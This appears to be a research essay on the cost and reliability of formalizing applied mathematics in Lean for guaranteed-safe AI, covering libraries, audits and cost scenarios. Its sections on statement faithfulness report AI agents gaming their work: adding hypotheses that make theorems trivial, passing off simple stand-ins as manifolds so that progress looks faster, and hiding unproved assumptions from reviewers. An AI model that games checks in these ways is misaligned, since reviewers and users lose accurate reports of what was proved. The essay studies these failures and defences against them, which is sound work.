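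Fabian Immler built a solver for ordinary differential equations in Isabelle. It computes a region that certainly contains the true solution, rather than a single approximation. He and Johannes Hölzl published the project's first paper in 2012. In 2018 Immler used the solver to confirm the computations behind Warwick Tucker's proof that the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere, behave chaotically. This required formalizing the numerical methods and the theory of how solutions depend on their starting points and where they cross a given surface. The formalization left out a separate argument in Tucker's proof about solutions near the origin.

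Sylvie Boldo and colleagues took a short C program that simulates waves on a string and proved in Rocq that its output is close to the true solution. They had to bound the error from using finite steps and the error from rounding. The usual approach to rounding, which adds up the worst case at every step, gives a bound too large to be useful. Boldo found an exact expression for the rounding errors in which most of them cancel. A proof covering the whole program appeared in 2013.

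The group then turned to finite-element methods, which engineers use to solve partial differential equations on complicated shapes. In 2017 Boldo, Clément and colleagues formalized the Lax–Milgram theorem, which guarantees that many such problems have exactly one solution. They later formalized integration theory and then, by 2024, a standard family of finite elements. Mathlib has since added the main ingredients of Lax–Milgram, and Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens could build on them directly.

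Both projects ran for years, but the groups were small and had other work, so any estimate in person-years would be guesswork. Even for Boldo's tiny numerical program, the group had to prove facts about the equation, the numerical method and the C code.

### EconCSLib and applied research papers

*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a Lean library for research on topics where economics and computer science meet, such as auctions, voting and recommendation systems. In July 2026 the library held 986,391 lines. Garg had used AI to formalize 20 papers in full, 14 of them his own, and four more in part.

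Missing background held up all four unfinished papers. Two need results from computational complexity. One needs Poisson processes, which model events that arrive at random, and stopping times, which the tank proof needs too. The fourth needs a proof that stochastic subgradient descent converges. This optimization method works from noisy information, and close relatives of it train neural networks.

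Garg estimates that formalizing a paper uses about one week's quota on a $200 monthly subscription, or roughly $50. Urban's topology run would have cost 40 times as much at direct prices as by subscription. If the same ratio holds here, formalizing a paper would cost around $2,000 at direct prices.

EconCSLib's shared material on probability and random processes runs to 76,470 lines, nearly five times as much as its finite mathematics and graph theory. Garg singles out continuous probability as especially hard in Lean. But the library grew out of what particular papers needed, so its size does not show how much work a systematic treatment would take.

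### Coverage of the ten subjects

The table lists a central gap for each of the ten subjects. A theorem missing from Mathlib may still exist in a separate Lean library or another proof assistant, in which case filling the gap should take less work.

| Subject | What libraries held in late 2026 | A central gap in Mathlib | Best evidence of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary differential equations | Mathlib: existence and uniqueness of solutions. Isabelle: Immler's solver | Nagumo's theorem, on regions that solutions never leave | Immler's project, 2012 to 2018 |
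| 2. Partial differential equations | Separate Lean libraries: steady-state equations, weak Navier–Stokes solutions | Integration by parts with a boundary term | ATLAS: 35 million tokens per statement. Armstrong and Kempe: 20,000 lines for Sobolev spaces |
| 3. Stochastic processes | Mathlib: martingales in discrete time. A separate Lean project: Brownian motion | Itô's formula | ATLAS: 38 million tokens per statement, for general probability |
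| 4. Markov decision processes | EconCSLib: basic theory. Isabelle: algorithms for finitely many states | Bellman's equation for a continuous range of states | Part of EconCSLib's 76,470 lines on probability |
| 5. Control theory | Mathlib: the calculus needed to state the theorems | Lyapunov's stability theorem | – |
| 6. Hybrid systems | KeYmaera X, a specialized prover. Isabelle: some verification methods | A safety theorem for barrier functions that covers switching | – |
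| 7. Convex optimization | Mathlib: convex sets and functions. M2F: the first part of Rockafellar's book | Convergence of stochastic subgradient descent | M2F: 755 lines per page. ATLAS: 113 million tokens per statement, for combinatorial optimization |
| 8. Numerical analysis | Isabelle: Immler's solver. Rocq: wave equation, finite elements | An error bound for a standard finite-element method | Boldo's projects, more than ten years |
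| 9. Learning theory and neural networks | Separate Lean libraries for statistical learning and for neural networks | A safety theorem for a network that controls a physical system | ATLAS: 15 million tokens per statement, for statistics |
| 10. Imprecise probability | Mathlib: ordinary probability and the separation of convex sets | Worst-case averages as minimums over sets of distributions | – |

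The entries for convex optimization and partial differential equations are the most reliable, because Garg and Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens name those gaps directly. The other entries are less certain, because none of the 2026 papers discussed here surveys those subjects. An AI system could also fill several of these gaps within weeks, so anyone drawing up a budget should search the libraries again first.

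In the ninth row, Garg mentions work by Zhang, Lee and Liu on the core concepts of statistical learning. The library for neural networks is LeanDojo's *TorchLean*, which other Lean projects can import.

Half of the subjects have no measured AI cost: ordinary differential equations, control theory, hybrid systems, numerical analysis and imprecise probability. Any estimate for these has to use a rate from another subject. The figures for stochastic processes and learning theory also come from related material, probably its easier parts.

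### Is applied mathematics harder to formalize?

Much of the gap seems to result from neglect. Garg notes that Lean's libraries have historically concentrated on pure mathematics. Doll had thought serious results in elliptic equations were out of reach. Once a few people with good AI models took up the subject, it went from having almost nothing formalized to the formalization of new research in a year. There is also no sign in the ATLAS figures that applied textbooks are harder to formalize than pure ones at a similar level. Armstrong and Kempe credit better language models for much of the change, which suggests that the main obstacle had been the amount of labour.

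Applied mathematics does have extra costs, and most of them arise outside the proofs of the main theorems. One comes from constants. A textbook will often prove that "there is a constant $C$" for which some bound holds, and then let $C$ change from line to line. That is no use to someone who has to show that a tank stays safe with probability 0.999. Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens, for example, prove that any function $u$ in a suitable Sobolev space that vanishes on the boundary of a bounded region satisfies

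$$\int u^2 \le C\int |\nabla u|^2.$$

For a general region, Armstrong and Kempe prove only that some $C$ exists. For a box in $n$ dimensions whose longest side is $L$, they give the value $C=L^2/(2n)$, so a cubic tank 2 metres wide has $C=2/3$ square metres. They wrote out a formula for every constant in their final chain of results, which took extra work throughout the project but is necessary for a numerical guarantee.

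Simulating or controlling a tank by computer requires a further proof that pure mathematics does not. Once the proof assistant has accepted the theorems, someone must also prove that the program stays close to the mathematics, as Boldo's group did for the wave equation. Neural networks raise the same problem because they compute with rounded numbers.

Definitions may be the most persistent difficulty. Three versions of Sobolev spaces now exist in Lean:

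- Mathlib defines them through the Fourier transform, on the whole of space.
- Armstrong and Kempe attach a specific weak derivative to each function.
- Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens treat a function and its derivatives as a single point in a larger space.

Each choice is reasonable for its purpose, but anyone who wants to use the existence theorem from one library with the continuity theorem from the other must first prove that the two libraries' definitions agree. The libraries also use different versions of Lean, so their code may need updating before it can run together. Economics has a similar problem. Bei and colleagues independently built a second library called EconCSLib, in which human experts write the main definitions. Garg's version is more automated, and no one has checked much of its supporting code by hand.

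AI systems may make this worse, because they produce proofs faster than people can agree on definitions. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIProver*, cite an expert review of a formalization by Claude. The review found that the model was good at repairing individual proofs but poor at definitions and at designing how parts of a library fit together. *Coarse ellipticity and De Giorgi-Nash-Moser theory in the optimal range* offers a partial remedy. It restates its main theorems using only Mathlib's definitions and includes checked proofs that connect the two versions. Other projects can then use the theorems without adopting its whole library, though someone has to write the connecting proofs.

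It isn't clear who will maintain the applied work. Mathlib has reviewers who keep its parts consistent, but most of the applied work is in separate projects that depend on their creators. Armstrong and Kempe released their code under a licence that lets anyone adapt it, so others could take over. The ATLAS team formalized each book as a separate project and expects that people will have to help reconcile the projects' conventions. Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens have a library that runs from the definition of a weak derivative to smooth solutions, but they have prepared only two elementary inequalities from it for submission to Mathlib.

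## What machine checking leaves for people to do

Lean can check that a proof establishes its theorem, but it cannot check that the theorem is the intended one. In most of the runs described so far, AI systems wrote the statements as well as the proofs, so someone still has to compare those statements with the source or with what the specifier meant. People also have to choose definitions that other projects can use, merge separate projects and keep the result working. This work limits how much time AI systems can save, however fast they write proofs.

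### A stability theorem that applies to nothing

With the noise switched off, the tank from the opening section obeys $x' = -x$, so any deviation from the target dies away. Systems with several variables often obey $x' = Ax$, where $x$ lists the variables and $A$ is a square matrix. Control engineers test such a system by its eigenvalues. A number $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $A$ if

$$Av = \lambda v \quad\text{for some vector } v \neq 0.$$

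A standard theorem says that if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, every solution tends to zero.

If the formal definition leaves out the condition $v \neq 0$, every number is an eigenvalue of every matrix, because both sides of the equation are zero when $v = 0$. In particular, 1 is always an eigenvalue. Since 1 is not negative, no system, including the tank, meets the theorem's assumption, and the theorem is what logicians call vacuous. Lean still accepts it, and the proof becomes very short because the assumption implies that 1 is negative, and a false statement implies anything. The same argument would prove that every solution grows without limit.

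An AI system has made this omission. Mathematicians who reviewed one of the 26 books in the ATLAS library found a definition of "eigenvector" that allowed the zero vector, according to their comments in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*.

Anyone who tried to apply the vacuous theorem to the tank would notice the fault, because they would have to prove that 1 is negative. The danger is greater when the assumptions describe equipment. Engineers measure a heater's power and a sensor's accuracy and then assume those values, so nobody has to prove them. If two of these assumptions contradict each other, the safety theorem will be provable but guarantee nothing. An easy defence is to prove, alongside each theorem, that at least one system meets its assumptions. With the correct definition, the tank is such a system, since its only eigenvalue is −1.

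A definition can also be wrong without making a theorem vacuous. Someone who wants the tank to stay within 10 degrees of its target for four hours might write a condition only about its temperature after four hours. A controller could satisfy that condition and still let the tank overheat in the second hour.

An AI system that cannot finish a proof may add a hypothesis to the theorem. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from papers on dynamical systems. In the first paper, a system's path converges if the space it moves in has a certain property. The AI version assumed the property and then concluded it, so the theorem no longer mentioned the path, and the whole proof was `id`, the function that returns its input. The second paper proves how quickly a system with dry friction slows down. The AI version assumed that the velocity tends to zero, along with several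 other facts that the paper derives. Finding a system that meets these assumptions would not expose the fault, because the paper's own systems meet them. Anyone who used the theorem would have to do the difficult part of the proof themselves.

Sometimes an added hypothesis is a sign that the original claim is false. In UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, a programming-languages student describes using Claude Opus 4.7 to formalize eight theorems about rounding numbers. The student noticed that Claude had added restrictions to some of the theorems and asked it to remove them. Claude eventually produced counterexamples, which showed that the student's definition of "rounding to odd" did not cover some corner cases. Only the student and a coauthor could decide what the definition should have been.

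### What audits of the statements found

A formal statement is faithful if it means what its source means. Bai and colleagues tested this on 20 research papers in optimization. Their AI agents wrote each statement, checked it against the paper, repaired it if necessary and then proved it. All 20 projects compiled with no gaps. Four experts then compared the results with the papers, two to each paper, and judged 473 of 494 items (95.7%) faithful. The counts for the individual papers add up to 497 items, which would make the rate 95.2%. Thirteen papers had no faults, while the worst had 6 in 24 items.

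*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result in a subject that Mathlib barely covers. Their agents worked through a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations and fully proved 84 of its 175 statements. An AI judge compared 95 formal statements with the book and rejected 40 (42%). Some of the rejected statements covered only part of a definition, and others added hypotheses. In one case, the book proves a fact about square matrices of any size, but the agents only proved it separately for each size from 1 to 7.

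The true rate is probably somewhat lower than 42%. Two of the researchers rechecked ten statements that the judge had accepted and ten that it had rejected. They agreed with all the acceptances but with only eight of the rejections. If the same proportions held throughout, about 34% of the statements would be faulty, but ten rejections are too few to correct the rate precisely.

Subject matter accounts for only part of the difference between the two projects. Bai and colleagues used a newer model and built a 48,000-line library of background mathematics before they started. Their experts also read each statement in the context of its paper, whereas the AI judge was mostly given one statement at a time.

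Meek and colleagues ran the same judge on two earlier projects. It rejected 18% of the statements from Meta's combinatorics run, even though AI reviewers had checked every change, and 25% of the statements from M2F, the two-stage system that formalized textbooks on analysis. The M2F figure is weak evidence about faithfulness, because the judge usually had only the AI's own description of each theorem to compare with the Lean code. The human check of M2F described earlier found no faults.

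The ATLAS reviewers read the formal version of Richard Stanley's combinatorics course and approved most of it. The faults were in the hardest parts. The last two results relied on facts that the agents had assumed without proof, and one of those results used the faulty definition of an eigenvector. A high average score can therefore hide failures in the theorems that matter most.

Unfaithful statements inside a proof do not always matter. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) used one AI agent to compare parts of Anthropic's proof with the papers behind it and a second agent to check the first one's report. The final theorem was sound, but many intermediate results were narrower than the published ones or used other definitions. For example, a central step shows that certain curves are "modular". The published definition uses a geometric map onto the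 curve, while the Lean definition requires a function whose coefficients match numbers computed from the curve. Asher's agents found no theorem in the code that connects the two. This doesn't weaken the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because the final statement doesn't mention modular curves, but it does limit what other mathematicians can reuse.

A reader who trusts the kernel needs to check only the final statement and the definitions it depends on. For Fermat's Last Theorem, those definitions cover whole numbers, powers and equality. The tank's safety theorem also fits on one line, but its definitions include probability, Brownian motion, stochastic integrals and the controller itself. For a real system, they would also include a large world model. People therefore have much more to read for a safety proof than for a famous theorem.

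### How a wrong definition spreads

A fault in a definition affects every theorem that mentions it, and every theorem that builds on those. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) report that one of the early lemmas in their textbook depends on 79 Lean declarations. A mistake in any of them could change what the lemma means.

The combinatorics run shows two ways this can happen. Three chapters defined the same data type separately. Gloeckle and colleagues report that all three versions were correct, so the only harm was the extra work of connecting them. Moving the definition to a shared file at first made things worse by adding a fourth version.

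The Bender–Knuth involution caused more serious trouble. It takes a table of whole numbers and, in each row, swaps the number of entries equal to $k$ with the number equal to $k+1$, leaving out any $k$ and $k+1$ that are matched with each other in a column. For $k = 1$, unmatched entries 1, 1, 1, 2 in a row become 1, 2, 2, 2. The textbook needs five pages, with examples and drawings, to define the operation and show that it works. Agents working on different theorems wrote two conflicting definitions, both of them wrong. One ignored the matching, and the other changed the wrong entries when a row had too many copies of $k+1$.

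Some lemmas were true even for the wrong definitions, so agents proved them and added to the work built on the mistake. When a lemma was false, agents left comments and counterexamples but did not trace the problem to the definition. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that their own instructions made this worse. They had told the proving agents to focus on making progress and the reviewing agents to protect existing code, but correcting a definition breaks the proofs that depend on it.

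In the ATLAS runs, agents sometimes replaced a difficult object with a simpler one. For example, properly defining a manifold (a space that looks flat at close range, such as the surface of a sphere) requires a lot of supporting theory. If an agent gives the same name to a simple stand-in, later agents can prove theorems about "manifolds" that are really about the stand-in. Those theorems are often easier, so the project appears to speed up. Stricter reviewing reduced these shortcuts, but agents then hid unproved assumptions in less obvious places.

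The ATLAS software looks for ten warning signs, including theorems that merely return one of their assumptions and lists of requirements that no object in the project satisfies. It then extends each warning to every statement that depends on the suspicious one. These checks would flag a proof consisting only of `id`, but not a condition that mentions the wrong time of day.

Feng and colleagues relied on people to stop faults from spreading. Their textbook has a rule that lets one conclude that something holds for all objects if the object used in the argument is arbitrary. Without that condition, one could go from "this number is even" to "every number is even". The book states the condition at the end of a long definition, and the AI agent left it out. Lean accepted the definition because definitions need no proof. Later, an agent repeatedly failed to prove a theorem that used the rule,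 and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A person found the missing condition by working backwards through the dependencies.

The project took about six person-months of expert time and produced 85,000 lines of Lean. The experts dealt with more than 600 recorded issues and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. When they found a wrong statement that other proofs relied on, they often had to discard those proofs and have the agents start again from the corrected statement.

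### Choosing, merging and maintaining

A faithful definition may still be a bad one to build on. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) had AI agents formalize a theorem of Alexander Grothendieck's about the geometry of abstract spaces. The researchers wrote the statement themselves, using only Mathlib's definitions, so that the agents could not make the theorem trivial. The agents completed a proof of about 5,000 lines in nine active days. An expert then spent a week reviewing it as a possible library contribution and found that only one of the agents' 62 new definitions was done properly.

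Many of the other 61 were too narrow. The agents defined one construction only for the case that the proof needed, although mathematicians use it much more widely. Another definition gave a new name to the statement that one number is less than another. Lean's tactics recognize inequalities by their form, so they can fail when a new name hides that form.

The agents then spent about two weeks responding to the review. They handled specific requests well, including some that affected many files, but their definitions did not noticeably improve. They rarely found theorems to generalize beyond those the reviewer had pointed out. The review and revisions together took about three weeks, longer than the original proof.

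Writing good statements is slow for people too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months formalizing the main theorems of 50 recent papers, without their proofs. They considered 207 papers, but Mathlib lacked the definitions needed for most of the others. They formalized the theorems of only 2 of the 29 papers involving partial differential equations and 4 of the 14 involving probability. One difficulty was unstated conventions. A paper may refer to a "solution" of an equation without saying whether it must have ordinary derivatives or only weak ones. After the statements were published in August, AI systems proved 40 of the 50 in less than seven weeks.

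Merging projects brings back the problem of duplicate definitions on a larger scale. If ten teams formalized the ten applied subjects separately, there would be 45 pairs of libraries whose definitions might conflict. If they all connected their work to one shared set of definitions, they would need only ten sets of connecting proofs. But someone would first have to choose the shared set and persuade the teams to use it.

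AI agents can do some of the merging. In the Paper2Lean project, an agent looks for definitions that recur across papers and proposes a common version. The team's shared library has 61 modules, 38 of which are used directly by at least one of the 20 papers. But all the papers are about optimization, so they already shared most of their conventions.

Formalized mathematics needs maintenance almost at once. By the time experts reviewed the ATLAS version of Stanley's course, it no longer compiled with their version of Lean, which was only two releases newer. An AI system can probably fix most of the resulting errors, since Lean reports where they are. It is harder to decide whether to keep an old definition that many projects use or replace it with a better one. The Tau Ceti project is trying out an AI-managed library. Browning and colleagues are considering using its definitions for future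 statements, but they expect to review each one carefully.

### A flaw outside the kernel

People also have to maintain the proof assistant. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September 2026, describes how the security company got Lean to accept a tiny, meaningless proof of the theorem. The proof exploited a bug in a function that extracts part of a text string. According to its logical definition, the function should return an empty string when the input specifies one byte at an extremely large position. The compiled version, which runs faster, returned the whole string. Trail of Bits used both versions to prove that an empty string was not empty, and from that contradiction it could prove anything.

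The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. A developer proposed a partial fix about 90 minutes after the report and merged it at about three hours. Another developer removed the remaining disagreement five days after the report, and version 4.34.0-rc1 includes the correction.

The false proof used `native_decide`, a tactic that makes Lean accept the result of compiled code without checking it in the kernel, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean records this as an extra axiom, which anyone can see by listing the theorem's axioms. A project that allows only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

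Independent checkers such as nanoda, which guard against bugs in the kernel, also help here. They do not run Lean's compiled code, so they could accept the false proof only if their users allowed the extra axiom. *ProofVMM* (2026) summarizes Buzzard's proposed conditions for trusting a major formal proof. These include an independent check and a comparison of the statement with a trusted version. The comparison is needed because every checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

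### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in the 1960s that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. Let $h$ be the share of the work that people still do at their old speed, and let $s$ be the AI speed-up on the rest. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + \dfrac{1-h}{s}}.$$

Suppose formalizing a subject would take people 100 months. If people still do 5% of the work and AI does the rest 100 times as fast, the human part takes 5 months and the AI part takes 0.95. The total is 5.95 months, which is about 17 times as fast. Even if the AI part took no time, the 5 months of human work would limit the speedup to 20 times.

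| Share that stays human | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

If people do 5% of the work, making the AI ten times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 17 times to 20 times. Cutting the human share to 1% instead, with the AI at its original speed, raises it to 50 times.

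Nobody has measured $h$ directly, but we can estimate it roughly from the logic textbook. At the rates of the older projects, 10,000 to 50,000 lines per person-year, people would have needed 1.7 to 8.5 person-years to write its 85,000 lines. The experts spent half a person-year, which is between 6% and 29% of that. The true share could be higher, because people would probably have written shorter proofs and so needed less time. The experts also spent part of their time on work that AI had created, such as rewriting bad definitions, so $h$ can include tasks that a human project would not have had.

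There is good evidence that AI can take over some of the reading. Browning and colleagues wrote their 50 statements by hand, reviewed each one thoroughly, and then audited them three times with AI, twice using Claude Fable 5 and once using GPT-5.6 Sol. The audits exposed mistakes in 11 statements that people had already approved and, for another seven, mostly trivial assumptions missing from the published papers. The team fixed all of these before releasing the collection, and by October nobody had found another error. Contributors to Formal Conjectures, a collection of 3,604 statements, have merged 511 corrections.

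AI reviewers are most useful when they can prove their objections. A reviewer can try to disprove a statement in Lean, or try to show that a theorem is vacuous by deriving a contradiction from its assumptions. If either attempt succeeds, a person has only a short argument to read. An approval comes with no such proof, and in the Paper2Lean project an AI checker had approved the theorem that assumed its own conclusion. Wang and colleagues warn that AI reviewers can miss the same errors as the systems that wrote the statements, so they did not count an AI review as a guarantee. Using models from different companies should help, but Meek and colleagues found that two AI judges from different model families agreed on only 73% of their textbook statements.

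If AI reviewers did four fifths of the 5% of the work left to people, the overall speed-up in the example would rise from 17-fold to 50-fold. Handing over that much seems plausible for comparing a theorem with a textbook, which already states the intended meaning. It is less plausible for choosing definitions, which Ilin and Nugent's agents failed to get better at even with an expert's written comments. Browning and colleagues had people read every AI finding before changing a statement.

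## A worked estimate for the ten subjects

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much work it would take to formalize the applied mathematics that guaranteed-safe AI needs. The estimate below combines published figures with guesses where no figure exists. Anyone who disagrees with an input can replace it and multiply again.

The nearest published figures are for other bodies of mathematics. Wiedijk estimates 140 person-years for the undergraduate curriculum. *The Infinity Project*, from the American think tank IFP, proposes that the US government provide $112.5 million over five years to formalize all of mathematics, but gives no number of pages or price per page. *Formalizing All Indexed Mathematics as a Benchmark for General Reasoning* (Mayeux, 2026) proposes formalizing all 4.5 million publications in the main database of mathematical papers, but gives no cost.

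### People working without AI

Suppose that each of the ten subjects needs one 400-page textbook. With its other factors unchanged, Wiedijk's formula gives

$$10 \times 400 \times 3 \times 4 \times \frac{2.5}{1024} \approx 117 \text{ person-years.}$$

If the textbooks are as terse as research papers, a de Bruijn factor of 10 is more realistic than 4, and the answer becomes 293.

An older rule of thumb gives a similar result. In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a person about one working week. Cook (2026) quotes the estimate in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* to show how tedious formalization used to be. At 44 working weeks a year, 4,000 pages would take 91 person-years. This is weak confirmation, because Wiedijk helped produce both figures. At the Kepler team's pace of 15 pages per person-year,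 the same work would take 267 person-years.

Some of the 4,000 pages are already formalized. According to *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), Mathlib covers large parts of the undergraduate curriculum. But the libraries that *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) surveys still contain little numerical analysis. If a quarter of the pages can be taken from existing libraries unchanged, 3,000 remain and the estimate falls from 117 person-years to 88.

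The quarter is a guess, and it will go out of date quickly. According to the same survey, new public code repositories that mention Lean or Mathlib rose from about 60 a month in January 2024 to almost 3,000 in September 2026, though coding agents produced some of them. Overlap between the ten subjects would lower the total further, while background that the textbooks assume would raise it.

### The AI bill

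Formalizing 4,000 pages would cost $800,000 at $200 a page, which is what the combinatorics run cost in spring 2026. That run took a week, as did a typical ATLAS book, so agents could finish ten books in about a week if they worked on all of them at once without delays.

ATLAS is a convenient check because its 26 books together are almost exactly as long as the ten assumed here. Their average of $224 a page, worked out earlier, hides large differences. At the same token price, the counts in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* imply these prices for individual books:

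| Book | Pages | Price per page |
|---|---|---|
| Real analysis and functional analysis, two books | 268 | $21 |
| High-dimensional statistics | 131 | $37 |
| Probability | 175 | $91 |
| Partial differential equations | 136 | $109 |
| Combinatorial optimization | 66 | $188 |
| Differential analysis | 134 | $438 |
| Representations of Lie groups | 161 | $1,409 |

The first row probably cost so little because Mathlib already contained most of the material. Statistics, probability, partial differential equations and optimization together cost $95 a page, about half as much as the combinatorics run, but the agents finished only 82% of the statements. Differential analysis, which is closely related to partial differential equations but more advanced, cost four times as much per page, and a safety proof may well need it.

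The effort per theorem varies even more. *MathlibLemma* (2026) reports a cost of about 46 cents per proof for "folklore" lemmas, small facts that mathematicians use without writing them down. That figure excludes the time people spent selecting and reviewing the lemmas. At the other extreme, two of the applied papers that Garg formalized took well over 100,000 lines each, nearly as many as the whole combinatorics textbook. Much of that text deals with conditions that need a lot of measure theory, such as a strategy being optimal except in cases of probability zero. Controllers for noisy systems involve similar conditions.

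Gloeckle and colleagues expected a 3- to 10-fold saving, which would reduce the $800,000 to between $80,000 and $267,000. ATLAS already had one of the main improvements they wanted, a record of which tasks depend on which, along with a better way of merging changes. But Stanley's combinatorics course, the ATLAS book most like theirs, cost $147 a page, only about a quarter less than $200. The comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to count on the larger saving.

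Falling model prices are a safer assumption. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. In September 2026 it put the general rate at about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives 5- to 10-fold a year for the strongest models. It also cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and about threefold on another. Over the eight months to December 2026, the $800,000 would have fallen to about $145,000 at the 13-fold rate, or about $270,000 at the fivefold rate.

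These savings require people to keep buying the same level of ability, but they often buy a newer model and give it harder work. OpenAI's formalization of its Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours. Cook assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours for the 166-page paper, and concludes that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude. But that calculation divides hours of human labour by elapsed hours, during which OpenAI may have run any number of agents.

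A reader commented under Cook's post that the computing bill was $1 million or $2 million, but gave no source. If that is right, the formalization cost $6,000 to $12,000 a page, and human labor at $100,000 per person-year would have cost only about four to eight times as much.

### Statements that agents leave unfinished

In ATLAS's four applied books, agents left 57 of 314 statements (18%) unfinished. The work needed to finish such statements is a separate and very uncertain term in the estimate.

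The combinatorics book had 340 target statements in 500 pages. At the same density, 4,000 pages would contain 2,720 statements, or 272 per book. If agents left 18% of them, each book would have 49 unfinished statements. Suppose that $80,000 per book pays for the other 223, at about $360 each, and that every further statement costs a fraction $r$ more than the one before. Then $n$ further statements cost

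$$\frac{1+r}{r}\left((1+r)^n-1\right)$$

times as much as an average finished one. With $n=49$, the extra cost for all ten books is:

| Each statement costs more than the last by | Extra cost for ten books |
|---|---|
| 5% | $0.75 million |
| 10% | $4.2 million |
| 20% | $163 million |

Nobody has measured $r$. The last row is almost certainly too high, because the AI run on Fermat's Last Theorem filled an enormous prerequisite gap for perhaps $1.1 million. Filling a gap that large in each of the ten subjects would cost $11 million. That looks like a generous upper bound, since most of them probably need much less missing theory than Fermat's Last Theorem did. At the low end, newer models might finish everything at the ordinary price, as the agents did with the combinatorics book.

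### Work left for people

People still have to make sure that the 2,720 statements are the right ones. The best timing figure comes from *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 161 small programming problems with specifications that people wrote in Lean. One problem is to check whether a list of numbers reads the same backwards and has a sum no greater than a given limit. Writing a specification took 25 minutes on average and reviewing it took another 15, though some took over an hour. At 40 minutes each, the 2,720 statements would take about 1,800 hours, or one person-year.

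Forty minutes of writing and reviewing per specification is too little for safety work. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit the same specifications and found arguable errors in 80 of the 161. The benchmark's creators accepted every finding. So about half the specifications were faulty, even though the problems were far simpler than a stochastic integral. The logic textbook discussed earlier took six person-months of expert time, including a good deal of repair. At that rate, ten textbooks would take five person-years.

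Neither figure includes the work of fitting the ten books together. No project has measured what this costs for a set of AI-written textbooks, so the allowance here uses three indirect figures:

- The expert who reviewed Ilin and Nugent's project took a week to read about 5,000 lines. At the combinatorics run's 260 lines per page, 4,000 pages become 1.04 million lines, which would take 208 weeks, or 4.7 person-years.
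- The Carleson team chose to move only about a quarter of its text into Mathlib. Reviewing a quarter of the 1.04 million lines would take 1.2 person-years.
- Mathlib grows by about 400,000 lines a year and has about 30 maintainers. If each gives it one day a week, which is a guess, they spend 6 person-years on those 400,000 lines. At that rate, 1.04 million lines would take 15.6 person-years.

### Three scenarios

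The low scenario assumes that a quarter of the material is already usable, that agents achieve the full tenfold saving, that 40 minutes per statement is enough, and that experts review only a quarter of the new text.

The middle scenario uses the spring 2026 price, the 5% row for unfinished statements, and the logic textbook's six person-months of checking per book. It makes no deduction for existing libraries because it assumes that missing background adds about as many pages as those libraries save.

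The high scenario adds a second, more advanced textbook for each subject and assumes that every page costs as much as a page of ATLAS's differential analysis course. It also assumes a full person-year of checking per book, integration at Mathlib's rate, and ten gaps that each take as much work as formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. A person-year costs $100,000 throughout.

| | Low | Middle | High |
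|---|---|---|---|
| Pages to formalize | 3,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| AI price per page | $20 | $200 | $438 |
| AI cost of the main text | $0.06 million | $0.80 million | $3.5 million |
| AI cost of unfinished statements | 0 | $0.75 million | $11 million |
| Checking statements, person-years | 0.8 | 5 | 20 |
| Integration, person-years | 0.9 | 4.7 | 31 |
| **All human work, person-years** | **1.7** | **9.7** | **51** |
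| **Total cost** | **$0.23 million** | **$2.5 million** | **$20 million** |
| Same pages without AI, person-years | 88 | 117 | 586 |

The last row uses a de Bruijn factor of 4 for the low and middle scenarios and 10 for the high one.

The high total is almost 90 times the low one. Either would be right only if every input were wrong in the same direction, but the low total is harder to believe because it depends on a checking time that was inadequate for half of CLEVER's specifications.

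In the middle scenario, AI cuts human labour about twelvefold, from 117 person-years to 9.7. Total cost falls less than fivefold from $11.7 million, the cost of 117 person-years of labour.

### From person-years to calendar time

If five experts could divide the middle scenario's 9.7 person-years perfectly, they would finish in about two years. A hundred experts would finish in five weeks by the same arithmetic, but most of them would have nothing to do at first, because the subjects depend on one another. A plausible order has three stages:

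1. Differential equations, stochastic processes, convex optimization and imprecise probability, which can start from what Mathlib has.
2. Markov decision processes, control theory, numerical analysis and learning theory, which use results from the first stage.
3. Hybrid systems and neural networks that control physical systems, which also need control theory.

Agents could start on all three stages at once by taking the earlier theorems as given, but a faulty definition in the first stage would then ruin proofs in the other two. If experts instead settle the definitions of each stage before the next one begins, and this takes two months per stage, the project will last more than six months, even if agents write each stage in a week and the budget is unlimited.

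The same thing happens on a smaller scale within a single book. In the combinatorics run, 4,668 of the roughly 30,000 agents gave up because their task depended on something unfinished. Those agents used about a tenth of all the tokens, according to Gloeckle and colleagues.

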